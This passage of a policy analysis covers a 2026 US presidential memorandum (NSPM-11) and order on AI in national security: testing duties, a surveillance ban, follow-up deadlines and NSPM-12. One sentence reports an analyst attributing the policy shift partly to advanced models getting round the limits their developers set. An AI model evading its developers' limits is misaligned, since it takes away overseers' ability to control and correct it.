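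He approved of requiring both speed and safeguards, a position close to Jake Sullivan's in 2024. Small Wars Journal was more doubtful. It argued that advancing one aim had usually set back the other, and that Trump's plan depended on agencies being able to pursue both at once instead of making each tool pass a safety review first.

Nguyen's description of a move from civilian to in-house testing combines assurance testing by agencies with safety testing by CAISI, the civilian office. Agencies were already responsible for assurance testing before June 2026, and Trump expanded that work, with common methods and stronger contracts. He also removed CAISI's charter for safety testing, and NSPM-11 did not replace it. CAISI kept its agreements with companies but no longer had a role in the main presidential document on AI and national security.

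Nguyen also pointed out that Trump had banned unlawful domestic surveillance without settling who decides what is unlawful when a company and the government disagree. He wanted Congress to pay for independent evaluation and to write the ban and the new testing rules into law, which would protect them from the kind of repeal that had just ended Biden's rules.

In its 2025 Action Plan, the Trump White House described AI as a race for "global dominance" and promised to remove rules that held companies back. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association found the order of 2 June 2026 and NSPM-11 more cautious, because they introduced government reviews, required rigorous testing and banned unlawful surveillance. He attributed the change to advanced models getting round the limits their developers set, Claude Mythos proving very good at finding flaws in software, and the Pentagon's quarrel with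 Anthropic over who decides how the military uses AI.

His explanation fits the 2 June order well, since Mythos had made hacking an urgent problem, but it fits NSPM-11 less well. One restraint he counts is the power to end contracts with companies whose conduct conflicts with Trump's policy. The government may use this power against a company that wants stricter limits on military AI, as Anthropic did, so it is odd evidence of caution.

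Judging by the public texts, NSPM-11 is more careful than Trump's policy in 2025 but has fewer safeguards than Biden's in 2024, so Klare and EPIC don't contradict each other.

### What followed by December

Trump set deadlines of 90 and 120 days for most of the follow-up work, which fell on 3 September and 3 October 2026. Besides the weapons directive, agencies owed the following:

| Due | Task | Did Trump plan to publish the result? |
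|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Governance policy for AI in national security systems | Not stated |
| 3 September | Classified annex | No |
| 3 September | Roadmap for computing power and a test range | Not stated |
| 3 October | Joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance | Yes, after review |
| 3 October | Standard testing methods | Where appropriate |
| 3 October | Faster procurement, security partnerships, shared data and models, a reserve of outside experts, and training | Not stated |

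The governance policy matters most, because it could restore some of what the Framework required. The government does not appear to have published it, or the other documents in the table, by early December. But much of this work is internal or secret, so agencies may have met deadlines without telling the public. The reserve of outside experts may take longer. Small Wars Journal expected difficulties with security clearances, intellectual property and pay, since companies can offer these people far more than the government can.

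The budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems share responsibility for the governance policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*, which Trump issued a week after NSPM-11, sets out that committee's structure and the NSA director's role in protecting national security systems. Norris reports in *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* that the memorandum strengthened both the committee and the NSA and ordered a cut in duplicate or outdated policies. The new rules concern cybersecurity, so they do not replace the missing AI policy, but they make it likely that the NSA will strongly influence that policy too.

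Trump told the drafters to make their policy as consistent as is appropriate with M-25-21, the budget office's rules for civilian AI, which his own officials issued in April 2025. Those rules also have a category of high-impact uses, and require testing and an impact assessment before use. They let chief AI officers grant waivers, as the Framework did. They also call for a way to appeal decisions made with AI, which Patrick Toomey had found missing from Biden's memorandum. If the drafters copied all this, people on a watchlist might gain a right to appeal that Biden never gave them. If they decided that little of it was appropriate for secret work, EPIC's criticism would apply to the final rules as well as to NSPM-11.
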